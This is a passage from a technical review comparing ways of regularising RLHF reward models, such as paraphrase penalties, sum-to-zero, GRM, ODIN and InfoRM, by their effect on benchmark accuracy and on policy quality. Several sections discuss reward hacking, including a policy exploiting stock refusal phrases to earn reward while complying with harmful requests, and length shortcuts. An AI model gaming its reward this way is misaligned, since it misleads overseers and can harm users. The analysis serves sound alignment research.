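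Wu and colleagues note that the α that best balances accuracy and robustness differs by transformation, and that they chose 10 overall. If they chose this value using the altered pairs, the gains on those pairs are probably somewhat overstated.

### Was the lost accuracy real skill?

The rise in accuracy on altered pairs suggests that part of the standard model's RewardBench accuracy depended on the exact text of the benchmark, which is one of the three possible causes of a fall in accuracy. Wu and colleagues interpret it this way and treat accuracy on *reWordBench* as the better guide to quality, because a model that had only memorised the benchmark would get every altered pair wrong while getting every original pair right.

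But accuracy on altered pairs combines two things, namely how well a reward model judges answers and how well it copes with strange input. A model could become a worse judge and still gain overall because ciphers and misleading code comments no longer confuse it as much. A policy that writes fluent prose will seldom produce such input. Paraphrases are a closer match to what a reward model sees in use, and the accuracy on them follows from the published drops:

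| RewardBench section, paraphrased pairs only | Standard | Paraphrases as extra data | Paraphrase penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 88.6 | 89.9 | 89.1 |
| Chat Hard | 64.0 | 60.7 | 60.0 |
| Safety | 72.8 | 77.4 | 75.0 |

When these three sections are weighted by size, the regularised model was about 4.7 points behind the standard one on the original pairs and level with it on the paraphrased ones. Most of the accuracy it lost therefore seems to have depended on the original wording. The equal scores on paraphrased pairs also mean that the penalty made the model no better at judging fluent text that neither model had seen. Its gains on altered pairs came mainly from the other transformations, which is surprising for a method that trains only on paraphrases. On paraphrases, the extra-data method did better than the penalty in all three sections.

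The exception is Chat Hard, where the regularised model was 4.2 points behind on the original pairs and 4.0 points behind on the paraphrases. Chat Hard tests whether a reward model can detect subtle differences between answers, such as one being well written but off the point, and the penalty may have made the model less sensitive to them. The gap could also be due to chance, since with 456 pairs its standard error is about 3 points if the two results are treated as separate samples.

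Fresh prompts with checked answers would separate lost skill from lost fit more cleanly, but the study has no such test.

### Why Safety differs

Safety had the largest loss on original pairs and the only loss on altered ones. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because HelpSteer2 doesn't explicitly contain safety examples and so can't make the model more robust on them. But missing training data can't be the whole explanation, because they also point out that HelpSteer2 doesn't explicitly contain code or arithmetic, and the regularised model still improved on altered Reasoning pairs.

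The wording of refusals may also be part of the explanation. In many Safety pairs the better answer declines a harmful request, often with a stock phrase such as "Sorry, but I can't assist with that". A reward model that recognises the phrase will get these pairs right. The phrase remains recognisable after most typos, and transformations that affect only the prompt, such as the jailbreak templates, don't change it, but a paraphrase may replace it.

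The results fit this account. Paraphrasing lowered the standard model's accuracy by 11.8 points in Safety, more than in any other section, while the other transformations lowered it by only 9.1 points, less than in any other section. The penalty reduced the paraphrase drop to 3.9 points. The regularised model was about 2 points more accurate than the standard one on paraphrased Safety pairs, but about 2 points less accurate on Safety pairs altered by the other transformations. The regularised model appears to have lost a cue that works as long as refusals keep their usual form.

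Whether that loss matters depends on the policy. A reward model that recognises stock refusal phrases is useful when the policy refuses in those phrases. But if training could teach the policy to open with an apology and then comply, the policy could exploit the same cue to earn reward for complying. Neither downstream test measured how often the resulting answers were harmful.

### The answers chosen with each reward model

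Wu and colleagues used the reward models in two ways, both starting from a version of Llama 3 that others had fine-tuned on example answers. In the first, best-of-64, they generated 64 answers to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. They did this for the 2,985 prompts in RewardBench and the first 3,000 in UltraFeedback. In the second, they fine-tuned the policy for three passes on answers selected the same way for a random 90% of UltraFeedback prompts, then had it write one answer to each RewardBench prompt.

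Llama-3-70B-Instruct compared the answers, and the version published in November 2025 added Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a second judge. The regularised model's answers won more often than the standard model's in all three settings and with both judges, in up to 59% of comparisons. With about 3,000 prompts, 59% is much further from 50% than sampling error would explain. The regularised model's answers also beat the starting policy's ordinary answers 60% to 80% of the time.

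The most direct evidence of a trade-off comes from best-of-64 selection on the RewardBench prompts. The regularised model ranked fewer of the benchmark's answer pairs correctly, but it picked better answers when choosing among 64 of the policy's responses to the same prompts.

The winning answers might have won because they were longer, since judges tend to favour length. The appendix therefore repeats the comparison on pairs of answers whose lengths differ by no more than 3 tokens, leaving 100 to 250 pairs in each setting. The table gives the regularised model's win rate on these pairs.

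| Setting | Llama judge | Qwen judge |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64, RewardBench prompts | 58% | 50% |
| Best-of-64, UltraFeedback prompts | 57% | 54% |
| Fine-tuned policy, RewardBench prompts | 52% | 47% |

Wu and colleagues conclude, on weak evidence, that the regularised model is still ahead overall. With so few pairs, the standard errors are 3 to 5 points, and the Qwen judge's three results average 50%. Answers of nearly equal length may also be unusual, for instance short factual replies on which two reward models differ little. A regression that adjusts for length, like the one in AlpacaEval, would have used all the prompts.

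No people judged the answers, and the two model judges are not equally independent. The Llama judge also wrote the paraphrases that the regularised model learned to treat as equal to the originals, which may have brought the regularised model's scores closer to Llama's own judgements. Qwen had no part in the training, and its length-matched results are less favourable than Llama's.

The downstream tests also leave out the model trained with paraphrases as extra data. Training on paraphrases with the penalty helped, but this simpler method might have done as well. Downstream results are reported only for α = 10, so the best α for selecting answers could be lower, with a smaller loss of accuracy, or higher.

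### Why the less accurate model might choose better

Reward variance and beneficial errors can't explain these results, because they help only policy-gradient training. The regularised model must have ranked the policy's own answers better, at least near the top.

One plausible reason is that benchmark pairs often contain answers by two different models. If the stronger model has recognisable habits of wording, a reward model can use them to identify the stronger model's answers. The 64 best-of-n candidates all come from one policy and share its habits, so sensitivity to wording mostly adds noise there. The penalty would then lower accuracy on the benchmark and raise it on the policy's answers. Measuring on-policy accuracy would test this, but Wu and colleagues did not report it.

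The results may not carry over to policy-gradient training, which the study doesn't include. Best-of-64 moves the distribution of answers by a KL divergence of only about 3.2, and the fine-tuned policy was trained on answers selected this way. Neither test trains a policy against the regularised model for thousands of steps, which would give it more opportunity to exploit the model's weaknesses.

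A paraphrase penalty could also slow policy-gradient training by lowering the reward variance. Many of a policy's answers to the same prompt are near-paraphrases of one another, and the penalty gives them nearly equal scores. This is harmless if the answers are equally good, but not if the penalty has also reduced real differences in score, as the Chat Hard results suggest it may have.

### Later work on consistency

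Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) have since come close to replicating part of the study. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, they trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss and a penalty on the squared difference between the scores of an answer and its paraphrase. Across the three penalty strengths they tried, accuracy fell from 65.3% to between 64.3% and 64.6% on RewardBench 2, and from 61.3% to between 60.7% and 61.2% on the human preference pairs of Preference Proxy Evaluations.

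All six comparisons point in the same direction as the earlier result, but the drops are much smaller. They might be larger with a stronger penalty. The penalty weights were between 0.0005 and 0.002, which can't be compared directly with an α of 10 because the main loss functions and the scales of the scores differ. The preference loss on held-out pairs improved from 0.184 to between 0.171 and 0.174. However, the team chose the penalty weights partly for that improvement, so it isn't independent evidence that the regularised models were better.

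Tamber and colleagues applied the same penalty to models that rank documents by their relevance to a search query, where it slightly improved the average results. The contrast is probably because people care how an answer is phrased, while a document's relevance hardly depends on its phrasing. The team left paraphrase training out of the combined method they used to train policies because it added little resistance to attack, so their work doesn't test whether the gain in answer quality can be reproduced.

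Other researchers have adopted the benchmark but not the penalty. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a reproduction of *reWordBench* to compare its own method with standard training and one other robust method.

In one robotics study, resistance to rewording came with no visible trade-off. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, tested models that watch a robot's attempt at a task and score its progress from 1 to 5. They reworded the instruction but kept the recording the same. When the wording switched between describing the action and describing its goal, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave 61% of attempts both a failing score (1 or 2) and a passing one (4 or 5), compared with 16% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two models' average scores were equally far from the human ones. But when each model chose the best of 20 attempts,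 Claude's choices had an average true score of 3.98, while Gemini's averaged 3.22, barely above the 3.16 of a random choice.

Across 11 models, the rate of such contradictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the quality lost in best-of-20 selection. But the models with fewer contradictions were also more accurate, and pairwise accuracy predicted the loss almost as well, with a correlation of −0.81 calculated from the published figures. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of consistency.

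Jeung and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-VL-4B, with a penalty on the variance of its scores across rewordings of an instruction. Contradictions fell from 20.0% to 5.7% on the hardest kind of rewording, and the average error fell from 1.02 to 0.37 points. The penalty probably explains only part of this improvement, because the starting model's error was typical of general-purpose models not trained to score robots, and a dedicated 4-billion-parameter reward model from earlier work reached 8.6% and 0.46 points without the penalty. Training a model on the same recordings without the penalty would have shown how much it contributed.

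The robot models also have an easier task, because the wording of an instruction doesn't affect how well the robot did. The wording of a written answer can affect its quality. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of reward models, includes prompts that ask for a particular style, such as a precise legal definition of armed robbery or a casual explanation for teenagers, and adds two paraphrases of each prompt. A reward model does well only if it responds to the requested style, however the request is phrased. Such a test could show whether a paraphrase penalty has made a reward model ignore differences in wording that users care about.

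## What happens when the size of the rewards is held down?

A paraphrase penalty limits the difference between two particular scores, while some other regularisers limit how large any score can become. The main recent example of the second kind barely changed a reward model's overall accuracy but did change which pairs the model ranked correctly. The model became more accurate on pairs where the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, and less accurate on pairs where the right answer did.

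### Why scores grow and drift

The Bradley-Terry loss pushes the scores of a preferred and a rejected answer apart with a gradient of size σ(−d), where d is the preferred score minus the rejected one. The gradient is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.047 at a gap of 3 and 0.0025 at a gap of 6. Once a network ranks every training pair correctly, doubling all its scores always lowers the loss, so no finite set of scores is best. Only misranked pairs counteract this growth, because their loss rises as the scores spread.

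Since the loss depends only on the gaps between scores, it also doesn't fix their overall level, which can differ from prompt to prompt. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out that this is a problem for ensembles, because the minimum or median of several reward models' scores is meaningless if each model's scores sit at a different level. It adds a small penalty on (r(x, a) + r(x, b))², which pulls the two scores in a pair towards opposite sides of zero. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists this penalty as an option in the company's training library, off by default, with an example weight of 0.01.

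Penalising the squared sum of a pair's two scores centres them around zero but does not limit their size. Let m be the average of the two scores and d the gap between them. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on d and this penalty depends only on m, so in principle a reward model can satisfy both without misranking anything. Penalising the sum of the squared scores, which equals 2m² + d²/2, also restrains the gap.

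### Sum-to-zero regularisation

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trace the growth of the scores to the network's hidden states. A hidden state h is the list of numbers that the network computes for a prompt and answer just before scoring them. The last layer multiplies it by a list of weights w, so

r = ‖w‖ × ‖h‖ × cos ψ

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector and ψ the angle between the two. In their experiments ‖w‖ stayed close to its starting value of 1. The gaps could therefore widen only through the hidden states, and the distance between the hidden states of preferred and rejected answers did grow throughout training, with some pairs moving very far apart.

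Hong and colleagues conclude that over-optimisation comes mainly from an excessive spread in ‖h‖. They use "over-optimisation" to mean that the reward model's accuracy rises on familiar data but stalls or falls on new prompts and answers, which Lambert would call overfitting.

Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds λ times the following penalty to the preference loss, where B is the number of pairs in a training batch:

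penalty = [(1/2B) × Σ (r(x, a) + r(x, b))]²

The penalty is the square of the average score in the batch. Its gradient is the same for every score and equals the batch average divided by B. Hong and colleagues, however, give a gradient proportional to each answer's own score, and they rely on this to explain how the method restrains outliers. That gradient belongs to a different penalty, the average of the squared scores.

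The two penalties can differ greatly. A batch with scores of 10, −10, 8 and −8 has an average of 0, so the penalty in the formula is zero, but the average of the squares is 82. If the experiments used the formula, any restraint on extreme scores came indirectly, through the weights that all answers share. If they used the squares, the penalty restrained extreme scores directly, and for a pair that is always labelled the same way, it would balance the preference loss at a gap between the two scores of about 5.8 for λ = 0.001 and about 3.9 for λ = 0.01.

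The link to hidden-state length is also less direct than the explanation implies. With regularisation, the lengths were less spread out and changed less between familiar and new data. But the lengths Hong and colleagues plot range only from about 174 to 186 for one network and from about 91 to 93 for another. If individual answers vary that little, length can change a score by only a few per cent, and most of the difference between scores must come from the angle. The spread in length may result from overfitting rather than cause it.

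### From easy pairs to hard ones

The effect on accuracy is clearest on *RM-Bench*, where style favours the correct answer in easy pairs, the incorrect answer in hard pairs and neither in normal pairs. Hong and colleagues tested 8-billion-parameter reward models trained on 80,000 pairs from Skywork, a public preference dataset.

| λ | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
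| 0 | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

Raising λ to 0.01 increased accuracy by 7.9 points on hard pairs and lowered it by 6.5 on easy ones. These changes nearly cancel in the overall score because the benchmark has equal numbers of both. On a test set with 70% easy and 30% hard pairs, the same change would lower accuracy from 76.2% to 74.0%, which would look to a developer like an ordinary two-point loss. Preference data in which people usually chose the longer answer would have this kind of imbalance.

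The model with λ = 0 is an imperfect control. Hong and colleagues used the checkpoint that Skywork's developers released, so its training may have differed in other ways. The three regularised models don't have this problem, and the trade of accuracy on easy pairs for accuracy on hard ones is just as clear among them.

Hong and colleagues interpret the gain on hard pairs as a better grasp of subtle differences. But accuracy on the normal pairs, where style gives no help, fell by 1.5 points. A simpler reading is that the regularised model relies less on style. Relying less on style could still make the model more useful, since *RM-Bench* found some evidence that accuracy on hard pairs correlates with better policies.

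Overall accuracy also stayed about the same in an independent test. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, added the penalty to a 2-billion-parameter reward model, and its RewardBench average went from 72.25 to 72.23. Safety rose by about one point, reasoning fell by about one, and the two chat sections stayed the same. They did not test how useful this model was for improving a policy.

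Their own method, NormBT, starts from the similar observation that the Bradley-Terry loss makes larger updates for pairs whose hidden states are far apart, even when the ranking error is no worse. Pairs that differ in one decisive detail therefore have little influence. NormBT divides each pair's loss by the distance between its hidden states instead of limiting the scores. This raised both the average accuracy on RewardBench, to 73.57, and the gold score of answers chosen by best-of-n.

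### The policies trained with sum-to-zero regularisation

Hong and colleagues ran two policy experiments, both with λ = 0.001. For the first, they used ArmoRM as the gold model to label 51,200 pairs from UltraFeedback. They trained reward models of four sizes, with four random seeds for each size, then tested them on familiar and new prompts, with answers from familiar and new language models.

The regularised models agreed with the gold model more often in 15 of the 16 comparisons, although most differences were small. For Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy on familiar prompts rose from 85.0% to 85.4%. On new prompts with answers from new models, Kendall's τ rose from 0.587 to 0.611, which corresponds to an increase from about 79.4% to 80.5% of pairs ranked correctly.

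They then used the two Qwen reward models to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with RLOO for five passes over the prompts. The gold score kept rising with the regularised model but levelled off in the second half of training with the standard one. Centring the rewards can't explain the difference, because RLOO compares answers to the same prompt and any constant added to all their rewards cancels out. Regularisation must have improved either the gaps between those rewards or the ranking of the answers.

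This is evidence that the regulariser helps the policy, but not that it does so at the expense of the reward model's accuracy, because the regularised reward model was also the more accurate one. Hong and colleagues do not report repeating the policy runs, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

For the second experiment, they trained a policy of the same size against the 8-billion-parameter reward models and evaluated it on AlpacaEval.

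| Policy | Length-controlled win rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2,247 |
| Trained with the standard reward model | 8.41% | 2,180 |
| Trained with the regularised reward model | 9.02% | 1,337 |

Hong and colleagues report a 7% increase in win rate in their abstract. This increase is relative, and the absolute gain is 0.61 percentage points. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 9% has a standard error of about 1 point, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gain of this size would mean that the new policy beats the old one in about 52% of direct contests.

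The change in length is much larger. Answers were 39% shorter than those of the policy trained with the standard reward model, with no visible drop in win rate. Differences in reward scale are unlikely to explain this. Both runs used the same KL coefficient, and the regularised model's average reward rose over a range roughly a third as wide, so the KL penalty probably had more influence in that run. But a stronger penalty keeps a policy closer to its starting point, where answers averaged 2,247 in length. The shorter answers must therefore reflect what the reward model scored highly, which fits its reduced reliance on style.

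The reward model in this run scored 70.2 on *RM-Bench*, compared with 70.1 for the standard one. Hong and colleagues chose λ = 0.001 to balance accuracy on hard and easy pairs. They did not train a policy with λ = 0.01, which produced the largest shift, so the experiment doesn't show whether losing more accuracy on easy pairs would have helped or hurt the policy.

### Keeping the network able to write

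An earlier method restrains the hidden states. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) notes that a newly added scoring layer has random weights, and that training through it can damage what the network learned from ordinary text. With only 8,000 preference pairs for training, a fully trained reward model correctly ranked 65.1% of pairs on HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, compared with 68.8% for a model in which only the scoring layer was trained.

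Their method, the generalizable reward model or GRM, keeps the original layer that predicts the next word alongside the new scoring layer. Both read the same hidden states. The total loss is

(1 − α) × preference loss + α × text-generation loss

In the simplest and most reliable version, the text-generation loss falls as the network assigns more probability to the preferred answer's text, so the hidden states must stay useful for generating text as well as for scoring it. Yang and colleagues usually set α to 0.01, and a value of 0.1 gave worse results on unfamiliar data.

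GRM raised accuracy on almost every test, especially when training data were scarce or the test data differed from the training data. The table shows pairwise accuracy for a 2-billion-parameter reward model. The training pairs come from Unified-Feedback, and MT-Bench contains human judgements of chatbot answers.

| Training pairs | Method | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
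| 400,000 | Standard | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| 40,000 | Standard | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

The policies improved too. Yang and colleagues trained new reward models on 20,000 pairs labelled by a gold model. In best-of-n selection with up to about 400 answers, the 7-billion-parameter GRM reached a gold score of about 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the standard model. Under PPO with no KL penalty, the gold score fell early with the standard model but kept rising with GRM. GPT-4o then compared the resulting policies on 100 prompts. It preferred the policy trained with GRM on 68 prompts and the other on 27 when the smaller reward model was used, and on 73 and 21 with the larger one.

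GRM is a regulariser that improved both measures, but later work has qualified its success. Neither of the two GRM models that Razin and colleagues tested was the best choice for every policy. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that a different regulariser, which keeps the reward model's internal variables close to a chosen probability distribution, gave higher accuracy than GRM. Accuracy with this regulariser peaked at an intermediate penalty strength, but even extreme settings did better than the standard loss.

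### Losses that stop rewarding a wider gap

A developer can also change the preference loss so that it no longer rewards ever wider gaps. The hinge loss is

max(0, M − d)

which is zero once the gap d reaches a chosen margin M. Hong and colleagues compared it with the Bradley-Terry loss on their gold-labelled data. Accuracy on familiar prompts and answer models fell by 0.1 to 0.3 points in all four networks. On answers from new language models, the hinge loss did slightly better with both Llama networks and slightly worse with both Qwen networks.

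The normalised loss divides the gap between the two scores by √(r(x, a)² + r(x, b)²) before applying the Bradley-Terry formula. Doubling both scores therefore doesn't lower the loss. But the ratio can't exceed √2, so the model can't assign a preference a probability above about 80%. This loss did worse in every test, by 2.2 to 3.4 points on familiar data and by more on new answers. Hong and colleagues infer that softly restraining the size of the scores works better than removing its effect altogether.

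They also tried the opposite, a loss with extra terms that push the rewards of preferred answers further above zero and those of rejected answers further below it. This lowered accuracy in all 16 comparisons, which supports their view that excessive growth in rewards does harm. They didn't train a policy with any of these three losses, so it is unknown whether the small drop in accuracy from the hinge loss would matter in use.

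Label smoothing treats each label as having a small chance ε of being wrong:

loss = −(1 − ε) × log σ(d) − ε × log σ(−d)

With label smoothing, the loss is lowest when the gap between the two scores is d = log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.2 for ε = 0.1. If the gap is larger, training pulls the scores back together. Xie and colleagues found that label smoothing lowered the RewardBench average from 72.3 to 70.0 with one network and from 75.2 to 74.4 with another. They suggest that smoothing weakens all updates, including those on subtle pairs, which are already small.

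Holding down the size of the rewards doesn't always lower accuracy. In *GRAM* (2025), which trains a generative reward model, ordinary label smoothing raised accuracy from 68.4% to 69.1% on one test and from 82.1% to 82.5% on another, and a modified version raised it to 70.6% and 83.6%. In Yang and colleagues' experiments with 40,000 training pairs, label smoothing lowered the RewardBench average of a 2-billion-parameter model from 64.5 to 61.1 but raised that of a 7-billion-parameter model from 68.2 to 72.1.

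They tested the effect on policies only for the 7-billion-parameter model, using separate versions trained on gold-labelled pairs. The label-smoothed version was easy to exploit. The score it gave rose under both best-of-n and PPO while the gold score fell rapidly, and the results were worse than with the other methods. This is the reverse of the trade-off in question, since label smoothing had raised benchmark accuracy in a similar model but led to worse answers.

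This result is hard to interpret because both terms in Yang and colleagues' formula for label smoothing contain log σ(d). When ε is 0.1, the formula therefore only multiplies the ordinary loss by 0.8. This may be a misprint, but if the code used the same formula, the experiment did not test label smoothing.

### Thresholds for graded preferences

Some datasets record how strongly an annotator preferred an answer, for instance on a scale from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, train a reward model on such grades by learning a set of thresholds along with the scores. A gap between the two lowest positive thresholds, for example, stands for "slightly better". The probability of each grade is

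P(grade) = σ(upper threshold − d) − σ(lower threshold − d)

This loss has the same problem as the Bradley-Terry loss. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every gap already lies between the right thresholds, multiplying all scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 lowers the loss, which approaches zero as that number grows. They therefore add λ times the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss. This penalty applies only to the thresholds, but it also limits the gap for pairs with a middling grade, because that gap has to fall between two thresholds. Pairs with the strongest grade have no upper threshold, so widening their gap still lowers the loss.

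The best version of the method had a higher RewardBench average than a Bradley-Terry loss with hand-set margins in five of six combinations of network and dataset, and tied in the sixth. Its overall score on RM-Bench was higher in four of the six. With Llama trained on HelpSteer2, as with sum-to-zero regularisation, accuracy rose on hard pairs (from 36.3% to 48.7%) and fell on easy ones (from 90.8% to 79.8%). The overall score fell slightly, from 65.7% to 65.1%.

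That pattern did not hold for Mistral trained on HelpSteer3, where accuracy on hard pairs fell from 41.4% to 29.4% and accuracy on easy pairs rose. The comparison also changes the whole loss, not only the penalty, so it can't isolate the penalty's effect.

Afsharrad and colleagues also measured the gap in scores when the reward model misranks a pair. Compared with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, their method cut the number of errors on RewardBench from 433 to 282 and the average gap in the misranked pairs from 3.83 to 0.50. They argue that this matters for reinforcement learning, where confident errors can mislead the policy. Their main experiments don't train a policy, so the argument remains untested. The size of the gaps also depends on the scale of the scores, and dividing every score by 7.6 would shrink the average gap as much without correcting any errors. Dividing the average gap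 in misranked pairs by the average gap in correctly ranked pairs would allow a fairer comparison.

### Capping the scores after training

A developer can also cap the reward model's scores when using them, without changing how it is trained. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) applies caps to a method that uses a reward model at each token while the policy writes an answer. GPT-4 compared the resulting answers with the policy's ordinary ones on 300 prompts. When the reward had little influence on the choice of tokens, the uncapped version showed no overoptimisation. When the reward had more influence, tight caps lowered the reward model's score for the answers but raised the share that GPT-4 judged at least as good as the ordinary ones.

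A cap on the scores of whole answers can only turn differences among the highest scores into ties, so it can lower pairwise accuracy but not raise it. The benefit must come from ignoring differences at the top of the scale, where a policy under strong optimisation is most likely to find the reward model's errors.

The table compares the methods that change the reward model's training.

| Method | Accuracy | Policy trained or answers selected? | Result |
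|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-to-zero, gold-labelled data | Slightly higher | Yes, RLOO | Gold score kept rising instead of levelling off |
| Sum-to-zero, λ = 0.001, Skywork data | Level overall, with hard pairs up and easy pairs down | Yes, RLOO | Similar win rate, much shorter answers |
| Sum-to-zero, λ = 0.01, Skywork data | Level overall, with a larger shift | No | Unknown |
| Text-generation loss (GRM) | Higher | Yes, best-of-n and PPO | Better on both |
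| Hinge loss | Slightly lower on familiar data, mixed on new answers | No | Unknown |
| Normalised loss | Lower | No | Unknown |
| Label smoothing | Mixed | Yes, best-of-n and PPO | Worse, though the formula is in doubt |
| Threshold penalty | Mostly higher than with hand-set margins | No | Unknown |

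## What happens when a reward model is kept from using length and other shortcuts?

Sum-to-zero regularisation reduced a reward model's reliance on style and shortened its policy's answers, although its penalty has no term for style or length. Other regularisers directly target such shortcuts, which are features that predict the labels without making an answer better. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures four of them by counting an answer's characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers. If annotators favour long or well-formatted answers, a reward model that stops using these shortcuts can score quality more accurately and still lose accuracy on held-out labels from those annotators.

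### A worked example with 100 pairs

Suppose the longer answer is better in 60 of 100 test pairs and the shorter one is better in the other 40. Annotators label the 60 correctly, but in 15 of the 40 they wrongly prefer the longer answer because of its length. One reward model learned from similar labels and uses length. Another ignores length and picks the better answer 80% of the time in every group.

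| Group | Pairs | Length-using model picks the better answer | Length-blind model picks the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer better, label right | 60 | 57 | 48 |
| Shorter answer better, label right | 25 | 15 | 20 |
| Shorter answer better, label wrong | 15 | 3 | 12 |

In the last group, a model agrees with the label only when it picks the worse answer. The length-using model agrees with the biased labels on 57 + 15 + 12 = 84 pairs, and the length-blind model on 48 + 20 + 3 = 71. On corrected labels, the scores are 75 and 80. Ignoring length therefore lowers measured accuracy by 13 points and raises true accuracy by 5. A perfect judge of quality would score only 85% on the biased labels.

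In real data, the chosen answer is commonly longer than the rejected one. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found in *RRM* that this was true of around 60% of their 700,000 training pairs. They point out that if the figure were 80%, a model could reach 80% accuracy just by counting tokens.

### Separate heads for length and quality

An early method, *ODIN* (2024), gives the reward model two scoring layers, or heads, on the same network. One learns a quality score r_Q and the other a length score r_L. Their sum has to fit the preference labels, but the policy trains on r_Q alone. With d_Q and d_L for the gaps between the preferred and rejected answers' scores, the loss is

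−log σ(d_Q + d_L) + λ_L × [|ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length)] + λ_O × |w_Q · w_L|

Here ρ is the Pearson correlation within a training batch, and w_Q and w_L are the weights of the two heads. The second term pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards zero and the length score's towards one. The third term keeps the two heads from using the same features.

With ODIN, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.2% on a test set in which the chosen answer was longer in 66% of pairs. That drop is small enough that it could be chance, but it combines two larger changes. Accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.4% on pairs where the chosen answer was longer and rose from 39.3% to 45.4% on pairs where it was shorter. If the test set had contained equal numbers of each, accuracy would have been higher with ODIN (63.9%) than without it (63.1%).

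Policies trained with the ODIN reward model were better than those trained with the standard one, although the ODIN model was slightly less accurate. The team trained Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, with PPO and a simpler policy-gradient method, then had GPT-4 compare each trained policy's answers to 300 prompts with the starting policy's. Among policies whose answers averaged 210 tokens or more, the best ODIN policy at each length scored higher than the best standard one, even though the standard runs had a larger tuning budget. Eight college students who compared answers of similar length also preferred the ODIN policies.

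In a rerun by Liu and colleagues, whether ODIN improved the policy depended on whether the win rate was adjusted for length. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which here trains a policy to prefer the best of five of its own answers to the worst, as ranked by the reward model. Replacing their standard reward model with ODIN lowered the policy's raw win rate on AlpacaEval from 41.1% to 37.1% but raised the length-controlled rate from 33.5% to 48.3%. Their RewardBench comparison leaves out ODIN, so the rerun shows its effect on the policy but not its accuracy as a reward model.

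*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) uses a second model to predict the part of the score that comes from length, and trains the reward model so that its scores are uncorrelated with that prediction. Training alternates between the two models every eight steps. Because the second model can fit a curve, the method can also remove a bias that rises with length and then levels off.

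### Limiting how much the scoring layer can see

A developer may not know every shortcut in advance. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, instead limit how much information about an answer reaches the scoring layer. The network turns each answer into a probability distribution over a short list of numbers, s, usually 128 or fewer, and the reward is computed from a draw of s. The loss is

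−log σ(r(s_a) − r(s_b)) + λ × [KL(p(s_a) ‖ N) + KL(p(s_b) ‖ N)]

where a is the preferred answer, b the rejected one, and N a standard normal distribution. If every answer produced the same distribution N, the penalty would be zero but the scores would be useless. The network therefore pays for each detail that it keeps, and keeps only those that help to predict the labels.

InfoRM improved both reward model accuracy and policy quality in the original experiments. Accuracy was almost unchanged on familiar data (73.6% to 73.7% on helpfulness) and rose on unfamiliar data, from 65.4% to 66.6% on AlpacaEval and from 40.6% to 46.9% on TruthfulQA. GPT-4 preferred the InfoRM policy on 54.5% of helpfulness prompts and the standard policy on 12.0%, with the rest tied. In a separate simulation, the gold score kept rising under InfoRM but fell under the standard model.

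InfoRM's bottleneck is likely to keep length information when the labels are biased by length, because length then predicts the labels well and takes little information to encode. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) similarly object that compression alone can't guarantee the removal of a given bias. In their PPO runs, InfoRM policies averaged 0.5 and 1.6 points below those trained with a public reward model from Skywork. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), a later version of the InfoRM work, keeps the same objective.

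A successor, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), presents a method called CausalRM. It encodes each answer as a "causal" part, which the scoring layer uses, and a "non-causal" part, which the scoring layer doesn't receive. A decoder has to reconstruct the original hidden state from both parts, so neither part can be left without information. An extra head is trained to predict the labels from the non-causal part, and the encoder is trained to make those predictions fail.

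Despite the name, CausalRM's loss does not separate causes from correlations. If length predicts the labels, the extra head can use it, and the encoder responds by moving length out of the non-causal part and into the part that sets the reward. The evidence that CausalRM resists shortcuts is therefore experimental. In a test that measured only accuracy, the team added a fixed opening phrase to 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected training answers. On familiar test sets with the phrase added at random, the standard model lost 11.4 points and CausalRM lost 1.7.

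Their maths experiments measure both the accuracy of the reward models and the quality of the policies trained on them, grading the policies against an answer key. GoalRM, another method in the comparison, adds a loss that trains the hidden states to distinguish preferred from rejected answers. All figures are averages of three runs.

| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy, familiar datasets | Policy's correct answers, familiar datasets | Pairwise accuracy, other datasets | Policy's correct answers, other datasets |
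|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.9% | 67.8% | 83.0% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% | 82.2% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% | 82.5% | 49.9% |
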